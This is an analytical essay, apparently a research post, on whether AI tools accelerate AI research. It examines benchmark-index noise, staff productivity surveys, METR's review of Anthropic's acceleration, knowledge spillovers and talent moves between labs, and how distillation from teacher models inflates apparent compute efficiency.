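A lab whose tools made this progress 20% faster would gain an extra 1.4 points a year on a lab without them.

That is small compared with the existing differences between models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At 1.4 points a year, a lab would need about 17 months to open a 2-point gap. The choice of benchmarks matters even more. When Epoch uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 3 points instead of trailing by 2, a 5-point swing equal to about three and a half years of the effect.

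The index itself changes too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described the ECI as a combination of 37 benchmarks, four fewer than Epoch lists now. Adding benchmarks can change the scores of models that Epoch evaluated long ago, and so can a new fitting method like the one it adopted in November. A revision that moved one lab's models by a single point relative to another's would hide most of a year's effect. Labs also keep their own versions of the index. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch's. The gap of 2.4 points is again larger than 1.4, though the periods differ, so the choice of index may not explain all of it.

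Detecting a difference of 1.4 points a year between labs that use agents heavily and labs that don't would take about 16 lab-years of data from each group. With that much data, the difference would be twice its standard error, assuming that luck and measurement error make a lab's yearly gain vary by about 2 points (one standard deviation). Whitfill and Wu's whole panel has 27 lab-years, all from before heavy use of agents began. The calculation also assumes that the two groups differ in nothing else, although faster compute growth alone might give Anthropic 1.9 points a year over OpenAI.

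The 1.4 points a year also depend on the speed-up lasting. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a return to research of 1 means that 20% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 20% more efficient than they would otherwise have been, after which progress returns to its old pace. Tools that raised research effort by 20% and then stopped improving would add only 6.5 × ln(1.2), or 1.2 points, in total. To keep algorithms improving 20% faster, research effort would have to grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold, so the tools would have to add more to it every year. A regression of a lab's yearly gain on its current level of tool use would not distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting speed-up.

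### What staff report

Surveys offer a rough check on how large an effect a panel should find. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked technical workers by what factor AI had changed the value of their work. Their answers averaged about 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. One such study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI made experienced programmers slower in early 2025.

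Anthropic's surveys produce higher numbers. In the spring of 2026, staff reported a 4-fold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. By October, in informal Slack polls, they put the gain from the newest internal model at about 12-fold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. An earlier survey, for Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, covered only 16 people. METR's (2026) review of that report found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options.

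Code output gives another estimate, which doesn't rely on staff's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that code is as concise, and each line as useful, as before 2025, but agents may well write longer code than people do. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

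None of these numbers is the speed-up of AI progress, because staff are only one input. If staff have a weight of one third in research effort, as in the previous section, and the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute is 1, then making staff u times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of u. With a return to research of 1, the total gain in capability is

6.5 × ln(u) / 3

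| Estimate | Staff productivity | Research effort | Total gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, March 2025 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold | 0.6 |
| METR's survey, March 2026 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5 |
| Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 3.0 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.4 |

Even if the 4-fold gain were real, tools would explain only about 3 of the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

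OpenAI asked its staff a more useful question. It surveyed 101 people in its research organisation about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those two answers are enough for a crude estimate of all three inputs. Suppose that agents multiply research effort by u, and that compute has weight a and staff has weight 1 − a. A researcher who would just accept either trade must believe that

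u × 0.7^a = 1 and u × 0.6^(1 − a) = 1

The solution is a = 0.59 and u = 1.23. This implies that agents raise research effort by about 23% and that staff have a weight of 41%, within the range that Anthropic's accounts allow. The estimate treats the medians of two separate questions as one person's view, again assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 1, and relies on guesses about a situation nobody has faced. It also covers only three months, too short for a team to reorganise around the loss. Still, this is close to the question that Cunningham and colleagues wanted labs to ask their managers, and it gives a much smaller number than asking people how productive they feel.

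### Has Anthropic sped up?

The estimates above predict the output from the input. METR tried the reverse at Anthropic, where it examined internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, and METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

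Anthropic earlier stated that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace. Its estimates have gradually risen since. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical reports gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

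METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year on Epoch's scale, a 1.9-fold pace would add 13.5 points a year, about 11 of them from AI. That is nearly eight times the 1.4 points from a 20% speed-up, so a panel would be very unlikely to miss it. The difference would show within months in a comparison with a lab that had no such help from AI.

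It is also hard to reconcile with the surveys. In the table above, even a 12-fold gain in staff productivity yields 5.4 points in total. For that gain to yield 11 points, the return to research would have to be about 2, which corresponds to algorithmic efficiency growing 10-fold a year. Otherwise, either staff have a weight much larger than one third, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

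Factors other than AI tool use could also explain the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but experiments, staff and data remain possible causes. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's gain on public benchmarks came from catching up with the frontier. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. It adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

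OpenAI is a natural comparison because its researchers also use agents heavily. On its internal index, frontier progress since August 2025 is only about 1.2 times the rate that Epoch AI measures from late 2024. If heavy tool use nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it is odd that frontier progress on OpenAI's index has sped up so little. However, the two labs use different indices and starting dates, and only Anthropic's estimate is known to include several unreleased models.

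METR's report contains the evidence that could settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

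## Ideas, people and imitation across labs

McCandlish's worry about a roadmap assumes that labs can use what other labs find out. If they can, labs are not independent observations, and the basic regression would give the wrong answer even with perfect data, because it relates each lab's capability only to that lab's own inputs.

### The bias with two labs

Take two labs with research efforts R1 and R2. One more log unit of research effort adds b points to a lab's own capability. The other lab picks up a fraction s of the benefit, so it gains s × b. Leaving everything else aside,

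lab 1's capability = b × ln(R1) + s × b × ln(R2)

lab 2's capability = b × ln(R2) + s × b × ln(R1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (1 − s) × b × (ln(R1) − ln(R2))

A regression with year effects uses only differences like this one, so its coefficient on research effort is (1 − s) × b. But forecasters usually want to know what happens when research grows at both labs. Each lab then gains b from its own extra research and s × b from its rival's, for a total of (1 + s) × b.

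| s | What the comparison shows | What growth at both labs adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8b | 1.2b | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5b | 1.5b | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2b | 1.8b | 9 |

When s is 0.5, the comparison captures half of the direct effect of research and a third of its industry-wide effect. When s is 1, research creates no gap between the two labs, so the comparison cannot detect its effect, however large.

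The gap can be larger with more labs. If each of five labs gets half the benefit of every other lab's research, growth at all five adds 3b to each, six times what the comparison shows. The 3b figure is probably too high, because rivals often discover the same thing and a lab can't benefit from it twice.

The bias also distorts estimates of each input's relative contribution. Staff, experiments and AI tools all produce ideas, which can spread to other labs. A final training run mostly benefits the lab that pays for it, unless another lab trains on the model's outputs. In the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, one log unit of training compute adds 6.5 ECI points, and so does one log unit of research effort across the industry if the return to research is 1. With two labs and an s of 0.5, comparing them would still give 6.5 for training compute but only 2.2 for research. Research would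 appear to matter a third as much as training compute, even though the two matter equally in this example.

### What economists know about spillovers

Economists have tried to measure s, or something like it, in farming and manufacturing since the 1950s. *The Search for R&D Spillovers* (Griliches, 1998) reviews this work and sets out a more general version of the two-lab model. A firm's output depends on its own stock of knowledge, with elasticity γ, and on the whole industry's stock, with elasticity μ. All firms draw on the same industry stock, so comparing them can reveal only γ. If every firm's knowledge grows at the same rate, the elasticity is γ + μ.

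In the studies that Griliches considers reasonably well done, the elasticity for outside research is between half and twice the elasticity for a firm's own research. The industry-wide effect is then 1.5 to 3 times the effect measured by comparing firms, which corresponds to an s of 0.2 to 0.5 with two labs. Griliches thinks the published estimates may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish results that show an effect.

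If spillovers are large, studies of whole industries should find higher returns to research than studies of firms, but they don't do so consistently. Griliches suggests that knowledge loses value faster for the firm that discovered it than for the industry, so the two kinds of study should use different depreciation rates. That may be right, but the most direct test of the theory that spillovers are large has still not confirmed it.

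Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, followed a panel of US firms. One firm's research can help other firms by giving them ideas, or hurt them by taking their customers. The benefit from shared ideas was much larger than the harm from lost customers, and the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. To show that the research caused the gains, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives as an instrument for research spending.

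They also found that smaller firms' research benefited other firms less, because small firms tend to work in technological niches. The leading AI labs are all building much the same kind of model, so a ratio estimated across US industry could well be too low for them. It could also be too high, because labs keep a lot secret.

To estimate spillovers at all, economists have to decide which firms can learn from which. In agriculture, they assumed that research in one state helps states with a similar climate. For manufacturing, the economist Adam Jaffe used patents. If p and q are the shares of two firms' patents in each technical class, then

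closeness = Σ(p × q) / √(Σp² × Σq²)

Closeness is 1 for two firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for two firms with no patent class in common. A firm with 80% of its patents in language models and 20% in robotics has a closeness of 0.86 to a firm with patents split evenly between the two. To calculate the pool of research a firm could draw on, Jaffe multiplied every other firm's research spending by its closeness to that firm and added up the results. According to Griliches, firms with a larger pool were more productive and obtained more patents.

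### What moves with people

AI labs have tried to limit what rivals can learn from their papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. These rules may also have led some researchers to leave and take their ideas with them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that researchers at Zeki Data, a British data company, think the rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish.

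Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Among them, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
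|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Staff moves between two labs can be lopsided. According to figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way (Fortune, 2025). The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one.

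Some employees also return to a lab they left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 OpenAI employees with her to Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded in February 2025, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. Two of the start-up's leaders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A third, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning too, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). OpenAI therefore regained people who knew what Thinking Machines had tried.

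A lab may even learn from people it only interviews. Apple is suing OpenAI and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI.

#### Why headcount misses this

Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, so hiring one more raises the logarithm of its staff by about 0.0002. Even if staff explained all of the industry's progress, at a rate of 16.4 points per log unit, the hire would add only 0.003 points. But if she knows a method that makes training 10% more efficient, the method would add 0.6 points at 6.5 points per log unit of effective compute, about 200 times as much.

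When a researcher changes labs, her old employer usually keeps the method, because her colleagues know it and it is in the code. Headcount therefore shows a transfer even though the knowledge has been copied. Sometimes the old lab does lose knowledge, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running, which headcount doesn't measure either. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind, while DeepMind's research staff as a whole has kept growing.

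Data on specialisms help, but they are easy to misread. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialised in language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss. But if DeepMind hires two people for each one who leaves, it gains about 31 such specialists for every 19 it loses, so their number is growing even though their share of the staff may be falling.

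Headcount is also an inaccurate measure of research staff because it includes support staff. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that about one in six people at six leading labs works in recruiting and human resources, finance or law.

#### When the flow is one-sided

The two-lab model assumes that both labs pick up the same fraction of each other's research. If Anthropic picks up 0.6 of the benefit of DeepMind's research and DeepMind picks up only 0.4 of Anthropic's, then Anthropic gains ground even when research grows equally fast at both. With the value of b that fits the earlier example, 4.3, and research effort growing 3-fold a year, the gain is

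(0.6 − 0.4) × 4.3 × ln(3) = about 0.9 points a year

The fractions are invented, but 0.9 points is about half of what Anthropic might gain on OpenAI from faster compute growth. A regression would attribute the 0.9 points to whichever inputs grew faster at Anthropic than at DeepMind. Spillovers can therefore lead a regression to overstate an input's effect as well as understate it.

Chinese labs probably gain less from staff moving between labs. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese labs have to rely more on what they can read or work out for themselves.

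### How fast labs imitate each other

Researchers can work out a lot about another lab's unpublished methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, before DeepMind had published the details. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad outline of the design but not the exact architecture, the loss functions (what the model learns to minimise) or the training tricks. Its model, RoseTTAFold, used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80.3% on a standard measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

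Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several labs released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed about two weeks after the announcement to imitate o1. He compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once somebody had shown it was possible. Imitation took longer counting from the discovery than from the announcement, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 well before announcing it.

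This is the kind of progress that a comparison between labs is worst at explaining. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and says that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. If the current pace is 15 points a year, the old one was about 8. Suppose that reasoning models caused the whole increase and that every lab benefited equally. The year effects would absorb all 7 extra points a year, and the regression would give OpenAI's research no credit for them. (Reasoning models can't be the whole story, though, since the estimated change came five months before o1.)

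The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a broader measure of imitation. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the same labs are in both comparisons.

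All these lags depend on how one counts them. Suppose one closed model scored 158 in January, another scored 163 in May, and an open-weight model scores 160 in September. The open-weight model is eight months behind if one counts from the January model, which it has beaten, but only four if one counts from the May model. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both groups and measure the distance between them. This avoids jumps in the measured lag, but the result then depends on how the lines are fitted. With lags this short, the choice of method could easily change the result by a month or two.

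A short lag doesn't prove that ideas spread quickly between labs, either. A lab that is behind can catch up by copying, by having good ideas of its own or by buying more chips, and the lag depends on all three.

### What year effects leave behind

Year effects remove a spillover completely only if it reaches every lab at the same time and helps each one equally. Suppose one lab finds a method worth 5 points and a rival copies it a year later. In the first year, the year effect absorbs the average gain of 2.5, which leaves the inventor at +2.5 and the rival at −2.5. In the second year only the rival gains, so the signs reverse. If the rival also bought a lot of chips that year, the estimated effect of chips will include the gain from the copied method. Errors like this would cancel out over many labs and methods, but there are only a handful of leading labs.

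Unequal benefits are harder to deal with because they don't cancel out when labs are compared. Some methods, like those Gundlach and colleagues studied, save more compute in larger models. When all labs adopt such a method, the regression attributes the leading labs' extra gain to compute.

#### Weighting rivals by closeness

One remedy is to put the spillover into the regression as an additional term, as Jaffe did:

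c × Σ(closeness of rival × ln(rival's research effort))

This requires an estimate of research effort for every lab that matters, including those that disclose little. Closeness must also vary between pairs of labs. If every lab learns equally from all the others, a lab's pool is the industry total minus its own contribution. The year effect absorbs the total, leaving only the lab's own research effort with a minus sign, so the regression can't separate the spillover from the direct effect.

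Closeness between labs is difficult to measure. Patents are a poor guide to methods that labs keep secret, and published papers have become less reliable since DeepMind introduced its embargo. The specialisms of each lab's staff, which Zeki already records, might be a better measure. Location could also matter. Ho suggests that proximity in the San Francisco Bay Area helps the richest labs learn from one another.

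#### Using lags

Spillovers should take longer to show up than the effects of a lab's own research, because rivals have to learn about an idea and then build something with it. A researcher could therefore relate a lab's capability this year to its rivals' research last year. Griliches distrusts studies that find spillovers with no delay, and suspects that their results mostly reflect the business cycle.

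Using lags to compare AI labs requires uneven growth and frequent data. If a rival's research effort triples every year, the logarithm of last year's effort is always this year's minus 1.10, so the lagged figure adds no information. And if imitation takes four to seven months, yearly data are too coarse to show which lab moved first. The panel would have to be quarterly, but most estimates of lab headcount and compute are yearly.

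#### Using staff moves

The weights could instead come from the share of a lab's researchers who recently worked at each rival. These shares differ from pair to pair, change over time and can be much higher in one direction than in the other, so they have the variation that closeness measures may lack. A researcher would need the number of moves between every pair of labs in each period, preferably with each person's seniority and field. Zeki and SignalFire have data of roughly this kind, but SignalFire left Meta out of its figures on labs because LinkedIn doesn't separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company.

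A lab's success attracts staff, as it does other inputs. Some people left DeepMind partly because they wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, so arrivals from DeepMind could predict Anthropic's progress even if they contributed nothing to it. A researcher could check whether the improvement began before the recruits had time to affect a model. An instrumental variable would be better, and the law on non-compete clauses might provide one. California law voids most of these clauses, while British law allows reasonable ones, so the same job offer may be easier to accept in DeepMind's California offices than in London.

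All of these remedies are hard to apply to a small dataset. Five labs have 20 possible links, counting each direction separately, and Whitfill and Wu's panel has only 27 lab-years. Griliches had the same problem with about 30 years of data on 20 industries, and concluded that nobody could estimate the links one by one. Economists have to assume the pattern of weights and estimate only its overall strength, so the estimate will be wrong if the assumed pattern is wrong.

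### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Ho argued in April 2026 that spillovers are probably not strong enough for labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. Ideas flow in both directions, since the leaders also read papers and can study open-weight models. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory that models need and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and richer labs can use both. Researchers also move in both directions. Copying takes time too, because even a lab that knew exactly what to do would need perhaps three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to pay for research even though they can imitate other labs.

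Ho also cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending at related firms raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3%. He takes this as a sign that spillovers are modest, but the figure can't show that unless it is compared with the value of the firm's own research. In Griliches's survey, outside research is worth between half and twice as much as the firm's own.

Even if ideas flow both ways and each lab picks up the same fraction of the other's research, the smaller lab gains more, because the larger one produces more to copy. Suppose the larger lab has ten times the compute but the same number of staff. With the two-thirds weight on compute used earlier and an elasticity of substitution of 1, its research effort is 4.6 times the smaller lab's. At b = 4.3, its better methods would put it 6.6 points ahead if no ideas crossed between the labs, and 3.3 points ahead if s were 0.5.

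So copying saves the follower 3.3 points, or less than three months of progress. The leader gains much more from its larger training runs. Ten times the training compute adds 6.5 × ln(10), or 15 points, which is a full year of progress that the follower cannot make up by copying research.

| | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|
| Tenfold gap, no ideas copied (s = 0) | 17 months |
| Tenfold gap, half copied (s = 0.5) | 15 months |
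| Tenfold gap, everything copied at once (s = 1) | 12 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months |

The calculation supports Ho's view that copied methods can't close the gap. But it predicts that the followers would be much further behind than they are. Either something other than copied methods is helping them, or one of the assumptions is wrong.

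The size of the gap is the figure most likely to be wrong. Ho's factor of ten refers mainly to total compute, and a follower can put a larger share of its compute into final runs, as MiniMax seems to do. If the follower's methods were as good as the leader's, a seven-month lag would correspond to a 3.8-fold gap in training compute, and a four-month lag to a 2.2-fold gap.

Extra compute might also add less than 6.5 points per log unit at the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually let cheap models approach the best ones. It compares a model whose training compute grows 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget stays at $1,000. The difference in their prediction error widens at first and then shrinks. If the difference had already begun to shrink at the frontier, the open-weight lag should be getting shorter, but it grew slightly between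 October 2025 and early 2026. A small difference in prediction error could also still mean a large difference in benchmark performance.

Followers may benefit from the leaders' compute as well as their methods. A lab that trains on the outputs of a stronger model gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into that model, which published papers and new recruits can't provide.

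## Training on another lab's model outputs

Distillation needs a strong model, the teacher, and a model that a lab wants to improve, the student. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, training minimises

Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

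Outsiders can't get the full probabilities from a closed model, but they can get its text, and most people now call training on that text distillation too. It takes four steps:

1. The lab collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to write the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

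The student's recorded training compute includes only step 4, not the compute another lab used to train the teacher. The student's benchmark score depends on both, so the student's lab looks more efficient than it is.

### A lab with a tenth of the compute

Suppose two labs have equally good methods, but one has a tenth of the other's training compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score. If the model from the lab with more compute scores 50%, the other lab's model should score 31%.

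Now suppose the follower also trains on the leader's outputs, and that this is worth as much as having four times the compute. The follower recovers

0.79 × log10(4) = 0.48

which is 60% of the gap, and its model scores 42%. The regression includes only the follower's own compute, so the 0.48 ends up in the developer effect. The follower's methods appear to be four times as efficient as the leader's, although they are the same.

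The 60% doesn't depend on the slope, because the gap and the gain are both proportional to it. The follower would recover 30% of the gap if distillation were worth twice the compute, and 78% if it were worth six times.

A regression without lab effects would get the effect of compute wrong instead. The follower now trails by only 0.31, so comparing the two labs gives a slope of 0.31 per tenfold increase in compute, less than half the true slope. In a panel with lab effects, a steady benefit from distillation doesn't bias the estimates, because the lab effect absorbs it. But if the follower starts distilling partway through, the regression will attribute the gain to whichever of its inputs grew unusually fast at the time.

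Distillation could also help explain why followers are closer to the frontier than their compute suggests. If distillation is worth as much as a fourfold increase in compute, it adds 6.5 × ln(4), or 9 ECI points, which is about seven months of progress. By the earlier calculation, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute that copied half the benefit of the leader's research should trail by 15 months. Distillation would reduce that to seven or eight months, close to the average of seven months by which Chinese models have trailed since 2023. The match is partly luck, since the fourfold gain and the half of the research benefit copied are both guesses.

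### Nvidia's Minitron models

Nvidia and Microsoft look the most efficient of the developers in the regression, each with a compute multiple of about 60. Nvidia's Minitron models show how much of such a multiple can come from a larger model.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made two smaller models from Nemotron-4 15B, which it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through Nemotron-4 15B to find the parts of the network that mattered least, removed those parts, and trained the rest to match the original model's probabilities. The resulting models have about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each was retrained on only 94 billion tokens.

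The smaller models inherit most of their ability. Muralidharan and colleagues gave a pruned model and a randomly initialised one the same short training on 1.8 billion tokens. The pruned model's prediction error (loss) was 2.05, and the other's was 3.95. The finished 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro. Its parent scored 66.6%, and an earlier Nvidia model of similar size, trained from scratch on 40 times as many tokens, scored 54.7%.

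That 40-fold saving applies only to a lab that already has the parent model. For the whole family of three models, Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving at 1.8-fold. Training all three from scratch on the same data means training 28.1 billion parameters instead of 15.6 billion, or 1.8 times as many.

Mertens and colleagues record Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP. The usual formula gives the same number from the retraining alone:

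6 × 4.2 billion parameters × 94 billion tokens = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Training the parent took 6 × 15.6 billion parameters × 8 trillion tokens, or 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, over 300 times as much as training the student. The recorded figure also excludes the compute used to run the parent during retraining. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this was about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the student's own training took.

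| Compute counted for Minitron 4B | FLOP | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only, as recorded | 2.4 × 10^21 | about 350 |
| Retraining and a third of the parent | 2.5 × 10^23 | about 3.3 |
| Retraining and the whole parent | 7.5 × 10^23 | about 1.1 |

Minitron 4B does better than Nvidia's average in the regression. At its recorded compute, a typical Nvidia model from the same period should have log-odds of −2.1, but Minitron 4B scored 18.0%, or log-odds of −1.5. The extra 0.6 raises its compute multiple from Nvidia's average of about 60 to about 350. If all of the parent model's compute is counted, Minitron 4B is only about as efficient as a small developer's models, and if that compute is split equally among the three models in the family, it is about three times as efficient as a small developer's models. These corrected multiples are rough, because adding parents' compute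 throughout the sample would also change the slope, but an error of 100-fold or more in one model's compute is too large to ignore.

Minitron 4B is also the end point of the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. With its parent model's compute included, it took about six times as much compute as Google's Flan UL2, the starting point. The comparison then no longer shows a fall, though one using another small model might.

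The first Minitron models were built using Nvidia's own compute. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) pruned and distilled two models from other labs, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's NeMo 12B. They didn't have the data Meta and Mistral had used, so they first trained each original model on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data to make it a better teacher. For Llama, this extra training took nearly twice as much compute as training the smaller student model.

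The student of Mistral's model scored 69.5% on MMLU after training on 380 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost the same number of parameters, scored 65.3% after 15 trillion. Nvidia's pruning method accounts for some of this result, but Mistral's model already scored 69.0% before pruning. Sreenivas and colleagues don't report how many tokens Mistral's model was trained on, so their figures aren't enough to add Mistral's compute to the student's total.

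#### Microsoft's Phi models

Microsoft's high multiple may have a similar cause, but the case is weaker. Its small Phi models are known for being trained partly on synthetic text written by other models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so Microsoft's developer effect would include any benefit from that text. However, they don't say which Microsoft models produce the effect.

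Phi's compute figure is also harder to correct than Minitron's, because a model trained on synthetic text gets only examples from its teacher, whereas a pruned model contains part of its parent. Microsoft also needed skill to choose the topics, write the prompts and filter the results. There is therefore no basis for dividing the 60-fold advantage between Microsoft and the teacher models.

### How much compute distillation saves

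In the best-documented example of distillation between model families, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI collects these models' scores on the maths benchmarks AIME and MATH and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
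| Qwen2.5 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them for one pass takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training R1.

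Epoch AI says in a footnote that the student models had access to R1's full probabilities. That is probably a mistake, because DeepSeek and Qwen models divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond. If R1's written examples were enough to train the students, a lab could also train a student on the written outputs of a closed model.

Epoch AI compared the students with models trained without a teacher. The students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI finds such a large difference suspicious and warns against relying on either benchmark alone.

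One likely reason for the difference is that GPQA requires scientific facts as well as reasoning. Worked solutions show the student model how to break a problem into steps and check them, an approach that works on most MATH problems, but 4 billion tokens of examples can't contain many of the facts needed for GPQA. A small model also has less room to store facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse than its main ones on tasks that involve a lot of recall.

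Another reason is that the students learned to reason at length before answering, so part of the gain comes from extra computation at answering time, which pretraining compute doesn't include. Longer reasoning helps more on MATH than on GPQA, because GPQA depends more on factual knowledge, which reasoning can't supply.

The evidence is thinner for a broader set of benchmarks. OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the benefit of distillation, because other parts of its training helped too. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But Epoch AI infers the mini models' size from how fast they run, and reductions in tokens or parameters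 don't translate directly into reductions in compute.

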